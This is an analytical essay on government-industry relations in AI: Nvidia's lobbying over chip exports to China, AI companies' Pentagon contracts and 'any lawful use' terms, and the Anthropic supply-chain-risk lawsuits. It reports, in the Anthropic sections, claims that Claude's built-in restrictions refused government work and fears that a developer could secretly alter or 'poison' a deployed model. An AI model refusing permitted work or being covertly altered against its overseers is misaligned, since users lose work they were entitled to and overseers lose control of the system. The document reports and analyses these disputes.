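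The dinner gained Nvidia a few days at most. By April 15, Nvidia had disclosed that the H20 now needed a licence, which stopped sales, and that it expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and orders. The months of preparation had probably helped it more, because Chinese companies expecting a ban had bought $16 billion of H20s in the first quarter.

Huang then spent three months trying to reverse the decision. He travelled with Trump, testified before Congress and cultivated allies in the White House, according to a New York Times report summarised in OODA Loop's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China*. In July he met Trump in the Oval Office and argued that the United States was giving up a giant market to Chinese rivals. Within days, Nvidia announced that the administration was changing course. According to the report, he also had help from a former Silicon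 Valley investor in the White House, a description that fits David Sacks.

Two members of Trump's cabinet gave a different explanation for the reversal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the chips were part of a trade deal in which China would resume exports of rare earth magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 controls a negotiating chip. If so, the government stopped the sales in April and allowed them again in July in exchange for something it wanted, and Huang would have been pushing for a decision that officials had their own reasons to make. But both men were defending an unpopular decision, and a bargain with Beijing was easier to justify than a reversal prompted by a meeting with a chief executive.

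In August, the White House announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD could sell such chips in China if they gave the government 15 percent of the revenue (Brown, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*). Trump said that he had asked for 20 percent and Huang had bargained him down. The deal shows that the government could make Nvidia pay for access. It is weaker evidence that security officials were directing the company, since the payment doesn't make the chips any less useful to the Chinese military. The payment also gives the government a reason to want more sales. Few sales followed, because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

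### Blackwell refused, the H200 allowed

Nvidia also hoped to sell China a weaker version of Blackwell. Trump suggested in August 2025 that he might allow one, and before meeting Chinese president Xi Jinping in South Korea that October, he said the two might discuss it. The Wall Street Journal reported that senior advisers, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, talked him out of it. Trump said afterwards that the most advanced chips were for Americans. Huang had as much access to the president as in July, but this time he did not get approval for the sale.

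On December 3, Huang met Trump again and then spoke privately with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. He told reporters that he supported export controls but that the Chinese would no longer accept chips Nvidia had degraded for them. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, skipped the committee meeting and said of Huang, "I don’t consider him to be an objective, credible source." Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's top Democrat, complained that Huang was lobbying Republicans in secret.

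Five days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and the government's share rose to 25 percent. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the approval followed intense lobbying by Huang. That same month, Congress left a measure that Nvidia opposed out of the annual defence bill. The measure would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones.

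A Commerce Department rule in January 2026 set the other terms. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse a licence for the H200, but under the rule they would review applications case by case if the exporter met extra security requirements. A laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and Nvidia could ship China no more than half the volume it sold to American customers. The chips come from Taiwan, so the government could collect its 25 percent as a tariff when they entered the United States for testing.

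Nvidia got permission to sell a much better chip than the one the government had blocked in April. It also accepted a higher charge and a limit on volume, and it still could not sell Blackwell.

### Licences and sales in 2026

In November 2026, Republican chairman Brian Mast published chip export licence records in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). By May 11, Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell more than 3.4 million chips to companies with Chinese ties, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had approved 879,868, about a quarter, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The applicants may have asked for more than they expected to get.

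The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), some of the approved buyers were added to the list only after the bureau had cleared their licences, so not every approval was a case of one department allowing sales to a company that another had already listed.

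Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals and sometimes told them to approve sales over the objections of other departments, according to sources quoted by The Information. If the account is right, security officials had a say in the licensing process but could not block a sale. Kessler may have been carrying out a policy that Trump had already approved in public, so the account doesn't show that Nvidia controlled him.

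The licences produced few sales at first. Kessler told Congress in July that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing was also deciding case by case which imports to allow. The first deliveries to Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, came in August, and each company had to keep most of its allowance outside mainland China, according to James (2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

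Sales then grew quickly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter it reported in November (Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). If all were H200s, the government's share would be about $600 million.

### Whether sales keep China dependent

Huang argues that American chips should be the global standard and that restrictions have not slowed China's AI developers. Sacks made much the same case inside the White House. The argument is that programmers write software for the chips they have, so keeping Chinese developers on Nvidia chips leaves Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, with fewer customers and less money for research. In July 2025, Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

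Opponents, including Anthropic, answer that Chinese AI developers lack computing power more than anything else, so the United States should not sell it to them. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry at Tufts University, told NPR in April 2025 that even the H20 was better than many and perhaps most Chinese chips, and that China could not make as many chips as it needed. DeepSeek had used H20s, among other chips. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, warned that each day of delay let Chinese companies stockpile chips.

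Much of this disagreement depends on what limits Chinese chip production. If Chinese factories already sell every AI chip they can make, imported Nvidia chips add to China's computing power without taking business from Huawei. Miller's account suggests this was the case in 2025. Over a longer period, though, Nvidia's absence from the market could lead Chinese investors to fund more factories, as Huang fears.

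Dependence would also be useful to Washington only if it could credibly threaten to cut China off. Cutting China off, as in April 2025, gives Chinese customers a reason to switch to domestic suppliers. Beijing can also limit what its companies buy, whatever Washington allows. James judged in August 2026 that the H200 had come too late for Nvidia because domestic chips already dominated the Chinese market. If James is right, exports will not keep China dependent for long, though the United States might also gain less from a ban than the ban's supporters hope.

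For now, the evidence seems to favour the opponents somewhat, because China gets the extra computing power immediately while the benefits of dependence are uncertain. But Huang's argument is reasonable enough that an official could accept it without any favour from Nvidia. Epistemic capture is therefore possible but hard to demonstrate. Huang supplied the argument and stood to make billions from it, but Sacks and Lutnick may have believed it for their own reasons.

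### Huang's resignation and return

On November 12, 2026, Huang resigned over an undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and provides computing power that Chinese firms use remotely. Its business depended on a gap in the controls, which restricted chip sales to China but generally let Chinese companies rent the same chips abroad.

Four days later, the Commerce Department moved to close the gap with a new rule, which takes effect after 90 days. It requires licences for advanced chips sent to foreign data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Before the rule appeared, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that it could help the department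 answer its critics.

Nvidia announced the next day that it had stopped selling licensed Hopper chips to China. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace". Giving up lawful sales under political pressure looks like state enlistment, even without an order. But stopping may have cost Nvidia much less than the previous quarter's $2.4 billion suggests. Stanciuc reports that H200s were already piling up in Hong Kong because Beijing was holding back approvals.

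Administration officials also had views on who should run Nvidia. *Bessent on AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent said the board should hire a chief executive from outside and gave it ten days to explain whether the company had ignored signs of smuggling. Trump said he would like Huang to have a second chance, and the board reinstated Huang later that month. Huang told senators that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board about Huang's return.

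This was unusually direct government involvement in the leadership of a private company, so it supports the view that the state was in control. But the president used that influence to help the executive who had lobbied him most successfully. Nvidia's board may have wanted Huang back anyway, and Bessent's failure shows that the board did not have to obey every official.

Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, exactly a year after his private meeting with its Republican members. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he acknowledged for the first time that smugglers were getting Nvidia's advanced chips into China, but he maintained that the company had complied with export controls. Warren said the main questions were how Huang had profited at the expense of national security "and why our government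 let him do that" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

The committee wanted Lutnick to answer part of that question and authorised a subpoena in case he failed to appear on December 17. The New York Times had reported that Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm Lutnick ran before handing it to his sons, had worked with data centre companies in Southeast Asia that serve Chinese clients. His family may therefore have an interest in weak controls on such companies. The reporting does not show that this interest affected his decisions, and the department eventually issued the rule on remote access under Lutnick.

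### Congress and the defence bill

On the day of the hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, backed a group of chip export bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congressional leaders plan to add them to the annual defence bill. One of the bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Bessent opposed new legislation and said the government only had to enforce existing rules.

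Another of the bills, the Chip Security Act, would require some way, such as location checks or inspections, to detect whether anyone had diverted exported chips to a banned country. The chip industry opposed it. Yet Nvidia privately told one of the bill's supporters, Representative Bill Foster, that tracking chips was feasible, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised by Newsroom America. If so, the industry probably opposed the bill publicly more because of cost or lost sales than because it doubted that tracking would work.

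The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the May 2025 version had shorter deadlines. Rehman suspects that industry pressure led to the change but has no direct evidence. Rehman also objects that the bill doesn't require inspections to be random, so a smuggler could hide chips before a scheduled visit. An industry that cannot stop a bill may still weaken it through changes such as longer deadlines, which attract less attention than a vote.

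In the earlier model, a strong response to an alarming event is evidence against capture, and the response in November was strong. However, the scandal also made Huang more awkward to help, so it probably reduced Nvidia's influence while raising officials' alarm. Some of the policies also predated the scandal. A Senate committee had added the AI OVERWATCH Act to its version of the defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The scandal seems to have sped up decisions that were already under way.

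### Who decided

The case for capture is stronger here than in most of the AI debate. Huang's aims and actions are well documented, and policy shifted in his favor within days of his meetings with Trump in July and December 2025. This evidence largely meets Carpenter and Moss's requirement of action and intent. Their requirement of a shift away from the public interest is harder to meet, because it depends on whether exports keep China dependent, which is still disputed. The meetings also may not have caused the policy changes, since Trump may have wanted to allow the sales for the sake of a trade deal and met Huang when the decision was already close.

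Enlistment explains some government actions that capture does not. The government halted H20 sales at great cost to Nvidia, refused to release Blackwell, took a share of the revenue and later increased that share, and used access to chips in talks with Beijing. Nvidia needed the government's permission for these sales. But the government mostly got money and bargaining power, while Nvidia got the sales it had asked for. Nvidia was paying to follow its own plan, which does little for the state's strategy unless selling chips to China is that strategy, as Lutnick said.

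The record looks most like a series of bargains between Huang and Trump, who made the main decisions himself. Huang could persuade Trump on older chips but not on Blackwell, where senior advisers reportedly united against Huang. Nvidia also did worse once Congress became more involved. Its influence seems to have depended heavily on one relationship, which is a narrower and probably less secure kind of capture than Stigler described.

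The defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass in early December, would bar Trump for at least 18 months from offering Blackwell chips to Xi or approving them for Huang. The Commerce Department could still license the H200 case by case.

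## Military contracts with AI companies

The makers of frontier models needed the government less than Nvidia did, and several had rules against military work. By mid-2025, four of them had defence contracts. The order in which companies dropped their rules gives some idea of whether they sought this work or the government drew them in.

### How the bans ended

OpenAI prohibited military use of its models until January 2024. According to The Washington Times (2024), it then rewrote its rules to let work with the Defense Department proceed, after confusion about whether its projects broke them. The change therefore accommodated a relationship that both sides already wanted. The Pentagon was not yet a large customer, however. Fortune (2024) found that in the two years after ChatGPT's release, it awarded AI contracts worth about $670 million to nearly 323 companies, or about $2 million each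 on average.

In October 2024, President Biden signed a national security memorandum directing defence and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models faster, within limits set out in a companion framework. Two company announcements followed within two weeks. In one, Meta, which had banned military use of Llama, opened the models to US defence agencies and contractors. This came days after the Reuters report on Chinese military use of Llama, which gave Meta its own reason to show that it was helping the United States.

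Anthropic announced that it would supply its models to defence and intelligence agencies together with Amazon and Palantir, a maker of data analysis software (Newsio, 2025). The three companies probably could not have negotiated the deal in the two weeks after the memorandum. Anthropic says its first federal deployments came before July 2024, so its government work probably began before the memorandum.

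In December 2024, OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, a maker of drones and other weapons, on defences against drone attacks. The deal was between two private companies, although Anduril sells to the Pentagon. In February 2025, when its main rivals were all already open to defence work, Google dropped a pledge not to use AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) compares this reversal with OpenAI's.

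Public announcements suggest that the companies moved first in most of these cases, though officials may have approached them privately. There is no public sign that the government threatened any of them. In April 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was "proud to and really want to engage in national security areas". These facts count against enlistment by pressure, but they aren't evidence of capture either, since the companies were changing their own policies rather than the government's.

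### What the 2025 agreements required

The Pentagon gave OpenAI its award in June 2025 and made awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI a month later. All four were "other transaction" agreements, which are flexible contracts exempt from many of the usual purchasing rules. One expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that such agreements are also a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals.

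The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a lawsuit, with help from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright. Each company agreed to build prototypes that would improve "military advantage" or "military utility", or "enhance military decision making". The uses ranged from combat and intelligence to logistics.

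The companies also agreed to advise the Pentagon by commenting on its plans for adopting AI, briefing it on where the technology was heading and taking part in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations. Google was to give briefings on how America's adversaries use AI. All four were to forecast the risks of their own future models, because the Pentagon believed they had "a clear vision" of what was coming next.

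These terms gave the companies a formal way to influence what officials believe, which could allow epistemic capture. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the companies' risk forecasts have so far had little evidence behind them and have stressed dangers, such as an AI arms race, that serve the companies' interests. Khlaaf wants independent experts to assess the risks instead.

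The Pentagon also had good reason to ask the developers, who know more than anyone about models they have not yet released. To show capture, a researcher would have to find a briefing that changed a Pentagon strategy in a company's favour. The released papers contain no such case.

The Pentagon could also influence the companies by giving them test data, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for future AI use, partly to inform which technologies they develop and release.

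### "Any lawful use"

At first, the companies' own policies still applied. When OpenAI (2025) announced its award, it said every use had to comply with its usage policies. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out to end such arrangements on January 9, 2026. That day, the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Defense Department, issued a strategy that called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

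Under this term, according to Defense One (2026), a military use of AI has to meet only the legal standard for the use of force in general, not a higher standard specific to AI. Hegseth's strategy also stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It required suppliers to deliver new models within 30 days of public release and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. A company that wanted more time to test a model for military use would therefore be at a disadvantage.

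OpenAI's acceptance of the Pentagon's terms is the clearest sign of enlistment in these contracts. In December 2025, Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers chatbots to about three million military and civilian staff. It started with Google's Gemini (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*) and later added xAI's models. The Pentagon wanted to add ChatGPT for "all lawful uses", which would prevent OpenAI from setting its own limits. OpenAI agreed in February 2026, after months of deliberation over whether its employees would accept this, according to *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026). Eight months earlier, OpenAI had required the military to follow its policies, which the new contract did not include.

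Less is known about what Google and xAI accepted. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI companies' technology on its classified networks. The companies included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. The Pentagon described the permitted use as "lawful operational use". The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals* (2026) presumes that the other companies took the same terms as OpenAI. But the Altoona Mirror (2026) reported that one company said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, so the terms may differ.

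### OpenAI's classified-network contract

OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks on February 27, 2026, after Anthropic refused to sign one without bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed". The agreement permits use for "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI says it protects three "red lines". The table compares the red lines with the contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

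| OpenAI's red line | Protection in the contract | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data the government buys | Covers only deliberate surveillance |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | The model may not direct them independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | The Pentagon can change its policy |
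| No high-stakes automated decisions | A human must approve decisions where the same rules require it | The same |

OpenAI obtained the clause on purchased data on March 2, three days after signing. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use the models. These additions suggest the Pentagon was willing to bargain, at least with a company that had already accepted its main demand.

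OpenAI argues that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes cannot loosen its restrictions. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* replies that contract law doesn't usually work this way and that the Pentagon can change many of the rules at any time. The published wording only partly supports OpenAI. A sentence about testing gives the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons a date of January 2023, but the sentence on human control mentions "Department policy" without a date.

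OpenAI relies more on technical safeguards. It runs the models in the cloud with its own filters and involves employees who have security clearance. It says fully autonomous weapons would need a model installed on the weapon itself, which the contract doesn't allow. That restriction is an obstacle for a drone that has lost its connection, but less of an obstacle for a weapon that can still reach a data centre.

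Trump put these safeguards in doubt in June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced Biden's memorandum. It ordered agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or substantially change it without government approval. Filters that OpenAI controls and updates could do several of these things. The memorandum also required agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive on autonomous weapons. OpenAI may therefore have to give up some of what it won in February or ask for an exception.

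### The request for a model that seldom refuses

Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons, so a model might refuse a lawful order even under an "any lawful use" contract. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found that a version of OpenAI's contract labelled P00003 included a Pentagon request for "minimal refusal rates".

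OpenAI says this was a Pentagon draft, that it rejected the clause, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon also denies that the two sides agreed to the clause. However, the records request excluded drafts, and none of the released papers is labeled a draft. A separate paper, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version of P00003 that day. A government lawyer first confirmed that the clause was in the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard that confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

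If OpenAI's account is right, the company turned down a demand and kept the contract, which suggests that it and the Pentagon depend on each other. If the first confirmation was right, OpenAI gave way on a safeguard and later denied it. In either case, the Pentagon asked for the change. It may have had good reason, since an ordinary chatbot may refuse legitimate military questions, such as how to defuse a bomb. But a general target of fewer refusals could also weaken the refusals that prevent serious harm.

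### Small sums and other motives

Money alone does not explain the companies' interest well. Spread over two years, the $200 million ceiling on each agreement came to $100 million a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $10 billion in June 2025, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI wins $200M US Defence Pentagon deal* (2025), so the full amount would have added about 1 percent. For Anthropic, which Fortune (2026) reported was on track for at least $18 billion in revenue in 2026, it would have added about 0.6 percent.

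The amounts the Pentagon committed were far smaller. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) shows an initial commitment to OpenAI of $1,999,998, which was less than the company then earned in two hours. Anthropic and Google started with the same amount. By March 31, 2026, the total for OpenAI was still about $2 million, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a database entry for the award. Later deals, such as those for classified networks, may be recorded elsewhere. Some firms do earn large sums from defence. The Bulletin also counted more than $5.8 billion that the Pentagon had earmarked for nine AI-related companies in one fiscal year.

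The companies may have wanted access more than immediate income. In August 2025, Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1, according to the government's purchasing agency (GSA, 2025). The federal government spends about $140 billion a year on technology, so an early discount could pay off later. The 2025 agreements also gave the companies regular contact with military planners. If the companies mainly wanted this contact, the small sums fit the capture reading quite well, because the companies accepted little money for a chance to influence policy. The sums also fit enlistment, because the government got the best models cheaply.

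Some companies may also have wanted to protect themselves from government punishment. OpenAI signed the classified-network contract on the day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. It said it wanted to "de-escalate" the conflict between the Pentagon and AI companies, and asked the government to offer its competitors the same terms. Fear is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's decision more than two weeks earlier to accept "all lawful uses" on GenAI.mil, because no one had yet seen how severely the government would punish a refusal.

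It is harder to tell conviction from self-interest. OpenAI says the US military "absolutely needs strong AI models" as its adversaries adopt the technology. The company was willing to risk trouble with its staff over a contract worth so little, which suggests that its leaders partly meant this. Prestige may also have been a motive, since banks and hospitals may see a supplier that the Pentagon trusts with secrets as safer, but there is little evidence that it was.

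The compliance condition implies that contracts this small cannot explain a company's agreement if agreeing meant giving up much that it valued. OpenAI therefore either gave up little that it valued or considered benefits and dangers beyond the contract. Its months of deliberation suggest that it gave up at least something it valued.

### What the redactions leave unknown

The Pentagon expanded the prototype agreements over time, but the government blacked out the descriptions of the additions. It also redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 27 contract. Readers can see that OpenAI engineers may work in combat support settings, including with regional commands, but not whether they can stop a use they consider unsafe.

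The Intercept found no such section in the papers on Google and xAI. This is weak evidence that those companies have less oversight, because the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks.

AI companies may not know how the military uses their models. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. The Brennan Center for Justice questions whether the Pentagon has enough data to monitor these systems, because many are proprietary.

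The secrecy matters more because contracts are setting rules that laws might otherwise set. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government purchasing, calls this "regulation by contract" in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) and doubts that it suits questions such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. The two parties to a contract can change it in private, without the public debate that a law goes through.

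Congress could demand the missing pages, but Trump made this harder on November 20, 2026, by ordering federal contractors to tell the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch. They must also withhold any communications that the administration considers privileged, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

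## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Of the four companies that received Pentagon agreements in 2025, Anthropic is the only one known to have refused the "any lawful use" term. The government then tried to cut it off from all federal work and from every defence contractor. This dispute supports the enlistment reading more than any other since 2024. Much of the evidence is public because Anthropic sued.

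### The demand and the refusal

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued on August 27, 2026, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the negotiations. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of Claude models for national security work. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

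The bans were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the models and had no technical means of enforcing the bans. The Pentagon did not at first treat the bans as a security problem. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's chatbot platform, and the Pentagon asked to be allowed to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two bans. From December, Dario Amodei traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the lawmakers who wrote existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. He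 repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The disagreement became public in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all AI contracts include the any-lawful-use term and Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The two men met on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term.

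Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The Pentagon would then declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

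Lin later found these threats inconsistent, since the first implies that Anthropic is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable. A defender of Hegseth could reply that a supplier the military cannot control is most dangerous when the military depends on it. Forcing Anthropic to supply Claude would have been the clearest form of enlistment, but the government did not carry out that threat.

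Amodei refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

### Two designations and a wider ban

On February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. In his post, he called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". He gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on its products six months to phase them out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that time.

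About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped an aircraft maker from using Claude to answer customer emails.

Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. He relied on two laws:

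- **Section 3252 of Title 10** dates from a period when Congress worried that global supply chains exposed Pentagon computers to attack. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons. The risk must be that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. The secretary must find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must tell Congress which alternatives he considered.
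- **Section 4713 of Title 41** is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It gives the heads of federal agencies a similar power over information technology, but the risk can come from "any person". The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond before the decision. An agency can postpone both if national security urgently requires it.

Neither law allows the secretary to ban contractors from all dealings with a supplier. The government later conceded in court that Hegseth's order to contractors had no basis in statute.

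Michael gave the reasons for the designation in a four-page memorandum dated March 2. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations, and complained that the company had used the negotiations for publicity and had behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract: "I think we are very close here."

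### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in California on March 9. On March 26, Judge Lin blocked the designation under section 3252, the government-wide ban, and the order to contractors. She ruled against all three in August.

Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The two restrictions had been in place for two years without causing alarm, the private negotiations had stayed polite, and the punishment came one day after Amodei's public refusal. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's statements to the press among the reasons for distrusting the company. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately, but Lin thought it had failed to show this.

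Much of the ruling deals with whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before use.

In a court declaration of March 17, Michael called it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In another declaration a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government's main argument was that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque.

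Lin concluded that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The Pentagon had also failed to tell Congress, as required, which milder measures it had considered. Its own rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on other points but rejected its argument that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and left the Pentagon free to replace Claude through ordinary purchasing decisions.

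### The Washington ruling

Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review an exclusion under section 4713, so Anthropic had to challenge that exclusion separately. On April 8, a three-judge panel refused to suspend it while the case continued. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one firm against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during the war with Iran.

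At the May 19 hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted that a court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On September 25, they upheld the exclusion over Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas's majority opinion for the D.C. Circuit gives three reasons the Pentagon could see a security risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent certain tasks. Those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing work for government users more than once. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed. In a passage quoted by Reuters, the majority warned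 of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supports AI regulation. It also held that the Pentagon had treated Anthropic fairly, because it notified the company promptly and then let it contest the decision.

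Lin's account makes two of the majority's examples look weaker. Lin's order describes one case of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, which involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. The dispute over the military operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive made a comment to a software vendor. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. A court that defers to the military may still accept that such incidents would worry a commander, even if each has an innocent explanation.

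In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Henderson disagreed with the majority about whether Anthropic met the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, according to a case summary by Krumins and Ligon (2026). The definition covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product in order to disrupt its use. The first two items describe hostile acts. If "otherwise manipulate" is limited to similarly hostile acts, a company that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks is not a supply chain risk. If the phrase covers any deliberate design choice that limits what a product does, Anthropic qualifies, but so does almost every other AI developer, since they also train their models to refuse some requests.

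Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress had explained which threats it meant. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

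### How both rulings can stand

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
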